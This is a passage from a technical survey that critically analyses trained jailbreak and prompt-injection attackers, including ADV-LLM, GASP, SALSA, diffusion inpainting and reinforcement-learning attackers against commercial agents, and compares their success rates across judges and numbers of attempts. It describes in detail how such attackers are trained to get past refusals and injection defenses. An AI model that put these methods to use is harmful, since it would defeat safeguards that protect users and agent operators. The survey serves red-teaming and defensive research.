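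The filter might also increase forgetting, since a dropped request gets no training in that round. But if the attacker starts to fail on that request, its number of successes falls below the limit and the request returns to training. This helps the attacker keep its ability to break each request, but it can still lose some of the different ways it had of doing so.

With ten attempts, ProAdvPrompter succeeded on 99% of the held-out requests against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again according to a phrase list. AdvPrompter with a warm start reached 46% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Retraining clearly contributed to ProAdvPrompter's success, since one round raised its success on the training requests from 53% to 83% under a stricter judge, Llama Guard 2. But ProAdvPrompter also places each request in a long hand-written template. Di and colleagues tested the template alone and found that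 it worked on about 1% of requests against the two Llama models, but nearly all requests against Vicuna and Mistral. A high score on the weaker models may therefore be very weak evidence of the trained attacker's ability, and ADV-LLM's starting text could create the same problem.

The loop can also amplify a judge's errors. When Di and colleagues applied it to AdvPrompter without the template, the attacker learned to ask for answers in the style of Shakespeare. The target model responded with harmless verse, and both the phrase list and Llama Guard 2 counted some of these responses as successes.

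### How much the judge and the number of attempts explain

Sun and colleagues report that ADV-LLM succeeds on the first attempt for 54% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and 68% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For AmpleGCG, they report 16% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 Turbo judged these attempts, with instructions to reject answers that lacked useful detail. The table shows the results on Llama-2-7B-Chat under all three judges.

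| Requests | Attacker | Attempts | Phrase list | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | AmpleGCG | 1 | 25.4% | 23.9% | 16.7% |
| AdvBench | ADV-LLM | 1 | 82.3% | 88.3% | 54.0% |
| AdvBench | AmpleGCG | 50 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 74.8% |
| AdvBench | ADV-LLM | 50 | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| MaliciousInstruct | AmpleGCG | 1 | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| MaliciousInstruct | ADV-LLM | 1 | 40% | 8% | 10% |
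| MaliciousInstruct | AmpleGCG | 50 | 63% | 47% | 44% |
| MaliciousInstruct | ADV-LLM | 50 | 95% | 80% | 60% |

The choice of judge strongly affects the scores but explains little of the gap between ADV-LLM and AmpleGCG on AdvBench. On the first attempt, ADV-LLM succeeds 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as AmpleGCG under every judge.

The number of attempts explains more of the gap between ADV-LLM and AmpleGCG. Under GPT-4 Turbo, the gap on AdvBench shrinks from 37 points with one attempt to 19 with 50, and AmpleGCG with 50 attempts beats ADV-LLM with one. ADV-LLM's advantage is therefore largest when the attacker gets few attempts, for example because a provider blocks accounts after repeated refusals, and smaller for a tester who can run thousands of attempts on an open model.

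Testing on requests seen in training inflates both attackers' scores. ADV-LLM trained on all 520 AdvBench requests and AmpleGCG on 318 of them. On MaliciousInstruct, which neither attacker trained on, ADV-LLM's first-attempt success rate falls from 54% to 10% according to GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it falls from 69% to 24%, although the success rate within 50 attempts is still 98%. The phrase list is also less reliable on the new requests. Judging with GPT-4 Turbo instead lowers ADV-LLM's first-attempt rate by about a third on AdvBench and by three-quarters on MaliciousInstruct. One explanation is that the attacker learned to prevent refusals, which its training filter rewarded, and that this carries over to new requests better than the ability to get a useful answer.

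The judge's effect is clearest in transfer to commercial models. An ADV-LLM trained against Llama-3-8B-Instruct attacked the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on AdvBench requests, with 50 attempts. Its success rate was 100% by the phrase list, 91% by Llama Guard 3 and 49% by GPT-4 Turbo itself, compared with 48%, 8% and 3% for AmpleGCG. ADV-LLM's relative lead is larger under the stricter judges. Part of this lead comes from the choice of open model to train against. AmpleGCG was trained against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and an ADV-LLM trained against the same model reached 29%.

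Repeated judging errors could in principle produce much of the 49%. The judge rarely makes mistakes on AmpleGCG's attempts, since even if all of that attacker's successes were errors, the error rate would be about 0.07% per attempt. But most of those attempts probably led to plain refusals, which are easy to judge. ADV-LLM's attempts lead to more ambiguous answers. In one example that Sun and colleagues present as a successful attack, GPT-4 Turbo is asked for a machine-learning model that discriminates, and it argues at length against building one.

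It is unclear how much of the real gap comes from training on the attacker's own successes, because ADV-LLM also differs from AmpleGCG in its starting text, the agreeing opening it aims for, its training requests and the model it starts from. Still, Sun and colleagues found that later rounds improved results on the two Llama models, while the first round was often enough on weaker models.

### GASP: learning from failures as well

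ADV-LLM discards failed suffixes, so it learns nothing from requests for which no suffix works. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) uses failures too, by training on comparisons between suffixes. Its attacker first trains on about three-quarters of 11,763 readable suffixes written by a model without safety training. It then searches for suffixes that work on a particular target model and fine-tunes on the results. This requires only the target model's replies, not its probabilities.

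For each request, the attacker writes 20 to 25 suffixes and converts each into a vector in a continuous space, where similar suffixes should lie close together. The search tests two of them at random. A statistical model then predicts how well each of the others will do and how uncertain that prediction is, and the search uses both to choose what to test next. This technique, Bayesian optimization, finds a good suffix with about six tests instead of 25. The search can only choose among suffixes the attacker has already written, although Basani and Zhang describe it as exploring a continuous space. It therefore depends on the attacker's proposals, as AdvPrompter's search does.

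A judge scores each answer, and fine-tuning uses the best suffix, q⁺, and a worse one, q⁻. The loss, from a method called ORPO, is

L = −log p(q⁺ | x) − λ log σ(log [odds(q⁺ | x) / odds(q⁻ | x)]),

where the odds of a suffix are p / (1 − p) and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the better suffix. The second falls as the attacker becomes more likely to write the better suffix than the worse one, with λ controlling its weight.

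Even if all six suffixes fail, the attacker can learn which came closest. This should help most with hard requests, for which ADV-LLM has little or no data. But it only works if the judge can tell the failures apart. If the target model gives six plain refusals, their scores should be nearly the same, and the ranking will be mostly noise. The first term of the loss also trains the attacker to imitate the best suffix, even if that suffix failed.

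Basani and Zhang found that ORPO produced higher success rates than ordinary fine-tuning. Di and colleagues also added failures to their loop, using a similar method, but saw only a slight improvement. Failures may matter less there because the loop already focuses on hard requests and has many successes to learn from.

GASP's results depend on the judge even more than ADV-LLM's do. The table shows success within ten attempts on 100 requests that Basani and Zhang created for testing. Their own judge, GASPEval, uses a language model to answer 21 questions about each answer.

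| Target model | Attacker | Phrase list | StrongREJECT | GASPEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AdvPrompter | 52% | 71% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | GASP | 58% | 84% | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvPrompter | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GASP | 0% | 31% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AdvPrompter | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GASP | 1% | 34% | 71% |

On the two Llama models, GASP scores below AdvPrompter with the phrase list but far above it with the other two judges. Basani and Zhang checked the answers by hand and found that many were harmful but included warnings, which the phrase list wrongly counted as refusals. The phrase list therefore understates GASP's success here, though it mostly overstated ADV-LLM's. But GASPEval also guided GASP's search, so the attacker may have learned to exploit GASPEval's errors. StrongREJECT is the fairest of the three judges, and its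 scores for GASP on the Llama models are about half as high as GASPEval's.

GASP's lead also depends on which requests are tested. On HarmBench, GASP succeeded on 38% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and AdvPrompter succeeded on 39%, even with GASPEval as the judge.

GASP is also less amortized than ADV-LLM. According to the published procedure, it repeats the search for every new request, testing about six suffixes on the target model and returning the best one. If Basani and Zhang followed this procedure in their evaluation, GASP's success rate for a single attempt is actually the rate for the best of about six. The queries cost only $2.31 for 1,723 requests to GPT-4o, but an attacker that has to avoid detection would need to count all of them.

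## SALSA and diffusion models: attacks without a search against the target

Most of the attackers described so far learned from searches against the target model or from its replies. SALSA, from 2026, instead learns from 1,686 suffixes that GCG found against three other models, and it writes new suffixes without reading the request. A diffusion-model attack from November 2025 needs no attack data because it uses an unmodified general-purpose language model.

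### A small generator with no request as input

Rajput and Subramanyam built SALSA as a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress examples into short codes and rebuild them. Both networks are LSTMs, an older type of language model and far smaller than the 7-billion-parameter generators behind AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter. The encoder reads a suffix s and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over codes z:

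q_φ(z | s) = N(μ_φ(s), σ_φ²(s)).

The decoder takes a code from this distribution and writes the suffix one token at a time, with each token w_t depending on the code and on the tokens before it:

p_θ(s | z) = ∏_t p_θ(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1), z).

At attack time, the generator has no suffix to encode, so it draws a random code from a standard normal distribution p(z), and the decoder turns that code into a suffix of up to 20 tokens. This works only if random codes resemble the codes the decoder was trained on.

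Ideally, training would maximize log p_θ(s), the log-probability that a random code leads to the suffix s. That would mean averaging over every possible code, so training maximizes a lower bound instead:

log p_θ(s) ≥ E[log p_θ(s | z)] − KL(q_φ(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation E is over codes from the encoder. The first term rises as the decoder gets better at rebuilding the suffix. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the encoder's distribution equals the standard normal and grows the more they differ, so it keeps the codes where random draws from that normal will fall. The inequality holds because p_θ(s) is the average of p_θ(s | z) p(z) / q_φ(z | s) over the encoder's codes, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Rajput and Subramanyam compute the second term at each step of the encoder and average the results, so their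 objective differs slightly from this bound.

SALSA's training suffixes come from a public collection that Ben-Tov and colleagues built by running about 1,400 GCG searches. Three-quarters of SALSA's corpus (1,274 suffixes) comes from searches against Gemma2-2B-it, with 299 suffixes from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 113 from Llama-3.1-8B. Rajput and Subramanyam removed duplicates and starting strings but kept suffixes from partway through a search to give the generator more variety. They do not mention filtering by the harmfulness score that the collection gives each attack, so SALSA may be learning from many suffixes that seldom work. Liao and Sun kept only suffixes that had worked.

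### What the total variation bound guarantees

Rajput and Subramanyam argue that a generator close to its corpus should succeed about as often as the corpus. Let J(s) be the share of requests that the suffix s breaks, p_A(s) the probability of s in a random draw from the corpus, and p_θ(s) its probability under the generator. The average success rate of a distribution p is Succ(p) = Σ_s p(s) J(s), so

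Succ(p_θ) − Succ(p_A) = Σ_s [p_θ(s) − p_A(s)] J(s).

J(s) lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest if J is 1 for every suffix that is more probable under the generator than in the corpus, and 0 for all others. In that case it equals the total extra probability on those suffixes, which is the total variation distance:

TV(p_θ, p_A) = ½ Σ_s |p_θ(s) − p_A(s)|.

The factor of ½ is there because both distributions add up to 1. Whatever some suffixes gain, others lose, and the sum of absolute differences counts both. Swapping the two distributions gives the same limit in the other direction, so

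|Succ(p_θ) − Succ(p_A)| ≤ TV(p_θ, p_A).

The proof is correct, but it guarantees very little here because nobody measured the distance, which is probably large. The corpus distribution puts all its probability on 1,686 strings, so every new suffix from the generator adds to the distance. If 70% of the generator's output is new, the distance is at least 0.7. If all of it is new, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any success rate. The bound is tight only for a generator that mostly copies its corpus, which would hardly be worth training.

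A generator could write new suffixes and still be close to the wider distribution of suffixes that GCG might have found. But 1,686 examples are realistically too few to estimate how close it is, because the distributions cover so many possible strings.

The bound also applies to a single attempt, but SALSA relies on a hundred, and small differences add up over repeated draws. Two distributions at a distance d can agree on one draw with probability 1 − d, and on N independent draws with probability (1 − d)^N. The success rates after N attempts can therefore differ by up to 1 − (1 − d)^N. For example, a distance of 0.01 allows a difference of 63 percentage points after 100 attempts.

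### Results, mostly on old targets

With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA broke Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on all 100 AdvBench test requests and Llama-2-13B-Chat on 96% of them. These models date from 2023, and AmpleGCG-Plus scored 99% to 100% on them. On MaliciousInstruct, whose requests cover other topics, SALSA broke Llama-2-13B-Chat on 85% of requests according to an OpenAI safety classifier and 97% according to the HarmBench classifier.

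SALSA's clearest advantage is speed. It generated 100 suffixes in 0.041 seconds per request, compared with 3.46 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus, while a GCG search took 367 seconds. The 85-fold speedup over AmpleGCG-Plus matters less than it might seem, because the target model still has to answer up to 100 attempts, which probably takes longer than generating the suffixes with either method. SALSA's suffixes also don't depend on the request, so a tester could generate 100 of them once and reuse them for every request, as with a list of universal suffixes.

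On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests and AmpleGCG-Plus on at most 22%, again with 100 suffixes each. To find out how much of this lead came from SALSA's training data, Rajput and Subramanyam also drew 100 suffixes per request directly from that data. This method succeeded on 32%, so the choice of training data explains a large part of SALSA's lead.

The other 13 points are weaker evidence for the generator than Rajput and Subramanyam suggest. If one treats the two results as independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. A generator that had only memorized its corpus would also beat a uniform draw if it copied the better suffixes more often, although Rajput and Subramanyam argue that it could at best match direct sampling. A harder baseline would be the 100 suffixes with the best harmfulness scores, which are already in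 the collection.

Rajput and Subramanyam also tested SALSA on three newer open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B), and it broke all three on 100% of requests. They acknowledge that a 100% score cannot distinguish between methods. They also ran no control with random strings, which would show how much of the success comes simply from asking a hundred times.

### How success grows with the number of samples

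A single SALSA suffix broke Llama-2-13B-Chat on only 5% of requests. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding on every request, the success rate after k attempts would be 1 − 0.95^k. The table compares this prediction with the measured rates.

| Suffixes per request | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5% |
| 15 | 54% | 48% |
| 25 | 72% | 73% |
| 35 | 83% | 80% |
| 50 | 92% | 84% |
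| 75 | 98% | 92% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% |

The measured success rate falls below the formula's prediction after about 35 suffixes. With 50, the formula predicts that 8 of the 100 requests will remain unbroken, but 16 did. This would happen if some requests were harder to break than others. If the test with 50 suffixes had continued the test with 25, 27 requests would have survived the first 25 attempts, and the next 25 would have broken 11 of them, or 41%. A constant 5% chance per attempt would have broken 72%. The survivors behaved more like requests with a 2% chance of breaking per attempt. Repeated suffixes could also have contributed to the shortfall.

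However, this evidence for a group of hard requests is weak. The 5% comes from five successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Rajput and Subramanyam also repeated the 100-suffix test under five random seeds and got an average of 98.6%, so the 96% in the table seems to have been an unlucky run. A constant success rate of 4.2% per suffix would give 98.6% at 100 suffixes and 47%, 66%, 78%, 88% and 96% at the five intermediate budgets, all within about eight points of the measured figures. Requests probably do differ in difficulty, but the differences seem modest for this target. AdvPrompter's shortfall on Vicuna-7B was larger.

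### Filling in the prompt for a given reply

An ordinary language model generates text from left to right, so it gives the probability of a reply y given a prompt x. An attacker needs to go the other way, from a particular reply to a prompt that would lead to it. GCG and its successors have to search for that prompt.

A diffusion language model learns in a way that avoids this search. Training hides random parts of a text, and the model learns to fill them in using whatever remains on either side. It therefore learns a joint distribution p(x, y) over prompts and replies, and can fill in either from the other:

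p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y).

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) turned this into an attack in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*. For each request, they take the harmful reply that a benchmark supplies and put 64 blank positions in front of it. The model fills in the blanks over 64 steps, leaving the reply unchanged. They call this inpainting, after the technique of restoring missing parts of an image.

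In their main tests, Lüdke and colleagues generated attacks with LLaDA-MoE, a public model trained on 20 trillion tokens. They gave it no further training and did not use the target model while writing attacks. In the break-even formula, C_train is zero for the attacker, because the model's developers had already done the pretraining. Each attack also takes fairly little compute. LLaDA-MoE uses about 1 billion parameters per token, so by the 2NL rule, 64 passes over a prompt and a 20-token reply take about 11 trillion operations. The 2,000 prompts they wrote for each request would take about 21,500 trillion. A full GCG run against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 358,000 trillion, nearly 17 times as many, and its result is specific to one target. Neither figure includes the compute for the target model's answers.

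### How many samples it should take

Lüdke and colleagues argue that a limited number of samples should be enough, based on the probability α that one generated prompt succeeds against the target. They count a prompt as a success if its expected harmfulness score is at least some threshold τ. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N prompts succeeds is 1 − (1 − α)^N. A 95% chance of success therefore requires about 3/α samples, which is 300 if α is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

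To explain why α should not be tiny, they introduce a reference distribution q, which one can think of as the text that all these models trained on. Two distances matter. The diffusion model's prompts differ from the reference by a total variation distance of at most ε₁, and the target model's replies differ from it by at most ε₂. By the same reasoning as in SALSA's bound, a prompt's expected score on the target can fall short of its score on the reference by no more than ε₂. Any prompt that scores at least τ + ε₂ on the reference will therefore succeed on the target. If such prompts have a probability of Q under the reference, given the harmful reply, the diffusion model must give them at least Q − ε₁, so

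α ≥ Q − ε₁.

The result helps only if ε₁ is smaller than Q. If 1% of the reference prompts would work, the diffusion model has to be within 0.01 of the reference, and nobody has measured either distance. Safety training makes the second assumption harder to accept, because its purpose is to move the target's replies to these prompts away from ordinary text. Lüdke and colleagues answer that the reference could be the safety-trained target itself, which makes ε₂ zero. But then the shared training data no longer explain the overlap, and α has to be found by experiment.

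### Results, and the objection about filtered data

Lüdke and colleagues tested the attack on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, with StrongREJECT as the judge. It succeeded on every request against Phi-4-Mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Trying 2,000 copies of each request with random changes to spelling and capitals also succeeded on every request, so these models are too easy to attack to reveal much about how the two methods compare. The table shows results for three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra training against attacks. LAT disturbs the model's internal states during training, and MixAT combines this with text attacks.

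| Attack | Judge | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, run on each target | StrongREJECT | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| Random spelling changes | StrongREJECT | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrases by a model without safety training | StrongREJECT | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Inpainting | StrongREJECT | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Inpainting | HarmBench | 82% | 91% | 45% |

The paraphrases are the most useful comparison because they also provide 2,000 fluent prompts per request. Inpainting did much better, so its success does not come only from rewording the request many times.

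With 2,000 attempts per request, even occasional judging errors could inflate these rates. Plain refusals rarely cause such errors, since the random spelling changes scored only 2% on MixAT. But inpainting may produce more ambiguous answers, and its score on MixAT roughly halves under the other judge. The generator also receives only the reply, not the original request, so a prompt can drift toward something related but milder, as at least one of the published examples does.

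Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests against the August 2025 version of GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, with 100 prompts per request. Random spelling changes succeeded on 13%, and GCG suffixes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 4%.

In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) object that the method depends on the generator's pretraining data. Developers usually filter harmful material out of that data. If a diffusion model has rarely seen a certain kind of harmful reply, it may guess poorly which prompts lead to that reply.

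Filtering the diffusion model's training data has not stopped the attack on the broad topics in JailbreakBench. That may be because the generator needs to know how people ask for something, which takes much less knowledge than giving the harmful answer. Filtering is more likely to stop the attack on specialized topics, where it might remove the questions along with the answers. Comparing diffusion models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data would show whether it does.

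Lüdke and colleagues compared generators with different amounts of training data. Against MixAT, a model trained on 580 billion tokens succeeded on 5% of requests, while one trained on 2.3 trillion succeeded on 80% and LLaDA-MoE on 88%. This fits their theory, but the weakest model also started as an ordinary left-to-right model, which may explain much of the gap. Diffusion models with additional training to answer questions were poor attackers, apparently because that training weakens their ability to work backward from a reply.

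Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, call prompts like these data-specific because they reflect patterns in text that most models learn from. GCG suffixes are model-specific, since they mostly exploit the quirks of one model. This difference would explain why defenses built around model-specific attacks fail to stop inpainting. When Hu and colleagues included diffusion-generated prompts in adversarial training, inpainting's success rate fell from 98% to 32% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 99% to 14% on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

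### Does an attack have to fit the request?

SALSA is good evidence that a suffix does not have to be tailored to the request to work, at least on older models and with many attempts. Its 5% success rate per suffix is about the same as AmpleGCG's 5% to 6%, even though AmpleGCG takes the request as input. The comparison is rough because the targets and judges differ. A cleaner test would train two generators on the same suffixes, one with the request as input and one without.

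Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the question more directly. For each of four small open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. If a suffix had to fit its request, it should transfer best to similar requests. Similarity did help, but it explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any of the models. Also accounting for the specific request and suffix raised this to between 61% and 79%, because some requests were consistently easier to break and some suffixes were consistently stronger. A few suffixes failed on the request GCG had built them for but worked on others.

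Ben-Tov and colleagues found a likely reason inside the model why a suffix has little need to match the request. Just before replying, the model processes a few fixed formatting tokens, and the information it gathers there largely determines whether it refuses. Strong GCG suffixes dominate that step and almost eliminate the request's contribution in the later layers. This effect is stronger for suffixes that work on more requests. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the formatting tokens, nearly all the attacks failed.

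The diffusion attack, by contrast, writes each prompt for one particular harmful reply but does not fit it to the target. When Lüdke and colleagues kept the beginning of the prompt fixed, the attack succeeded less often, partly because the diffusion model sometimes filled in a refusal right after the fixed part. Rewriting the whole request therefore seems to be part of why the attack works.

Tailoring an attack to the request may matter more once developers have trained a model to resist suffixes. GCG suffixes found on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on none of the requests against the LAT and MixAT versions and on 7% against the version with circuit breakers. Even simple paraphrases, which are specific to the request but not to the target, succeeded on 20% to 59%. SALSA imitates GCG suffixes, so it would probably do poorly against such models too, though Rajput and Subramanyam did not test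 this.

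## Trained attackers against the models of 2026

AmpleGCG and SALSA learned from suffixes that GCG had found, but GCG finds fewer that work on some newer models. *The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar and Vats, 2026) ran GCG for 100 steps per request, which took about 15 minutes each time on an A100 processor. GCG broke Qwen-2.5-7B on 45% of requests but Llama-3.1-8B on only 5%. At that rate, one working suffix for Llama-3.1-8B takes about five processor-hours to find. The original GCG ran for 500 steps, so a longer search would probably succeed more often. Saving every candidate, as Liao and Sun did, would also yield more working suffixes.

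The decline is uneven. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a universal GCG suffix produced an average harmfulness score of 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B but below 0.05 on two larger Qwen2.5 models, which agreed to help and then wrote about something unrelated. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates of 62.6% on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 39.9% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and 4.0% on gpt-oss-20B. GCG can still supply training data from small open models.

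That data may not help much against recent commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG suffixes for prompt injection. In this attack, instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, make the agent carry out the attacker's task. Suffixes optimized on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rajput and Subramanyam report a much higher rate, 45%, for SALSA on GPT-4o, but that result is for jailbreaks of a 2024 model.

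### Learning without a corpus

Many recent attackers learn by reinforcement learning, often against the target model itself. The search happens during training, and the attacker's weights store its results. This method can work with access only to the target's replies, so it suits commercial models. It can also find kinds of attack that are in no existing corpus, while an attacker trained to imitate known attacks mostly learns variations on them.

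A corpus of attacks has advantages too. Kumar and colleagues could filter AmpleGCG's data again with a stricter judge and train a better generator on it. In reinforcement learning, each update usually uses newly generated prompts. Unless the developer saves the old ones, the weights are the only record of attacks that worked early in training, and the attacker may lose the ability to generate them. Reinforcement learning also requires querying the target throughout training, which can be expensive.

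The biggest problem is sparse reward. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares a group of prompts for the same task. If the K prompts in a group earn rewards r_1 to r_K, prompt i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. With a yes-or-no reward, a group is therefore useful only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each prompt succeeds with probability s, the chance of this is

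1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

A group of ten attempts has a 65% chance of including at least one success if each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, but only a 1% chance if each succeeds 0.1% of the time. Against a target that almost never fails, the attacker may train for a long time without a single success to learn from.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested trained attackers on dangerous requests for which thousands of earlier attempts had failed. A separate attacker was trained for each request, directly against one of the open models Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b. These attackers never succeeded in 11 of 12 combinations of request and target setting. Starting the training on easier versions of the target produced some successes in all 12, though average success rates ranged from below 1% to 61%.

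Direct training can work when the requests vary in difficulty. When Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight requests together, it succeeded in 56% of attempts on 39 unseen requests against gpt-oss-120b, slightly more than the curriculum's 54%. The easier requests probably supplied the first successes. Against Gemma-4-31B, direct training reached only 7%, compared with 44% for the curriculum, and in two of the three direct training runs the attacker learned essentially nothing. These figures depend on a language-model judge, and other judges agreed with pass-or-fail verdicts of this kind only about 78% to 90% of the time.

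### An attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Terra

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin et al., September 2026) reported prompt injection attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra, a commercial model from OpenAI. The attacker, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, learned only from whether each attack succeeded. The researchers trained it on the 180 GitHub cases in AgentDyn, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks, and tested it on all 560 cases, which also cover shopping and daily life.

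Two earlier reinforcement-learning methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra, even with ten attempts per case. PISmith encourages more exploration when successes are rare and gives each success extra weight, but this doesn't help if there are no successes.

Yin and colleagues kept PISmith's algorithm and added a curriculum of increasingly robust targets, chosen so that the attacker already succeeds occasionally against each new one. Before the final stage, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in 1.9% of attempts on the GitHub cases, and on 6.1% of cases within ten attempts. If the successes had been spread evenly across cases, the second figure would have been about 17%, so they came from a small group of cases. These few successes were still enough for training to raise the ten-attempt figure to 58.3%.

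The researchers then tried the finished attacker on other models without further training. The table shows the share of cases on which it succeeded.

| Target model | One attempt, all cases | Ten attempts, all cases | Ten attempts, GitHub | Ten attempts, daily life | Ten attempts, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (trained against) | 18.3% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |
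| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% | 16.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% |

Before training, the same attacker scored 0% on five of the first six new targets and 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2, so the gains come from training. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is notable because its defense, SecOPD, is designed to resist adaptive prompt injection.

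The GitHub column includes the attacker's training cases, so it overstates how well the attacker does on new tasks. Without them, its success rate against GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts falls from 45.0% to 38.7%. Against GPT-6-Luna, the attacker did far better on GitHub cases than on shopping cases, so part of what it learned may be specific to one kind of task. It still succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra on 29.9% of cases in AgentDojo, a different benchmark. Raising the target's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the attacker's success within ten attempts on AgentDyn only slightly, from 48.4% to 43.6%.

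GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, was much harder to attack, with a success rate of 7.3%. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train the attacker against it, so that rate may understate what the method could achieve. They tested no Anthropic model, and they don't report how much results vary between training runs. Some of the injected tasks are mild, such as posting a comment that praises a repository, so a successful attack in this benchmark does not always represent serious harm.

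The trained attacker was also a good starting point for attacking another model. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised its success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. The retrained attacker reached 73.9% on the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, which it had not trained against, compared with 22.0% before retraining. This makes an attacker model more likely to break even, because its owner may not have to start again with each release.

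### Goals that the attacker did not train on

An attacker can also be given a new goal. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to attack open models, with each goal described in ordinary language. A larger model wrote specific examples and a grading rubric for each goal, so training did not require a specialized classifier. Sparse reward was much less of a problem because the attacker succeeded about a third of the time before training.

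Average success rose from 33.9% to 85% on the training goals and from 20.9% to 29.4% on unseen goals. The two gains are hard to compare because a language model judged success on the training goals, while programmed detectors judged it on the unseen ones. Both versions scored zero on some unseen goals because the generated instructions had drifted from what the detector checked for. But there is also evidence of overfitting, since success on some unseen goals peaked before training ended.

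Another of their attackers, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on unseen goals. It was not the one that did best in validation, so choosing it for its test result would exaggerate the benefit of training. Successful attacks from the best of the trained attackers were on average slightly less diverse than those from the untrained model.

### Stored strings that beat a trained attacker

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) deals with sparse reward by scoring failed suffixes. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better. This estimate is part of the reward, so two failed suffixes can receive different scores. Training could therefore favor suffixes that GPT-4o-mini rates highly but that don't work.

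The comparisons helped more against the harder target. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing them lowered the success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano. On the full benchmark, the complete method succeeded on 58.0% of cases against Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written templates. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. However, the templates are fixed texts, while the trained method could make up to 260 queries per case.

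Although this method trains a generator, it is closer to a search attack than to an amortized one, because Chen and colleagues train the 1.5-billion-parameter generator separately for each pair of user task and injected task. In their transfer tests, they mainly reuse the strings it produces.

They compared these strings with an attacker trained by RL-Hammer, using GPT-5-nano as the source for both. RL-Hammer trained on 114 banking tasks with a budget of 3,900 queries. The strings came from five banking tasks, with at most 260 queries each. On eight pairs of tasks from across AgentDojo, the strings succeeded more often than RL-Hammer's attacker on four of five targets, including GPT-4o-mini (48.3% against 25.0%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (55.8% against 0%). RL-Hammer's attacker did better only on GPT-5-nano, where all its successes came from the two banking tasks in the set.

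A trained attacker therefore does not always transfer better than a stored string. However, the test covered only eight pairs, and Chen and colleagues chose the source tasks on which their method had succeeded most often. RL-Hammer may also have done poorly on other tasks because its training set was narrow.

### Replaying attacks on other models

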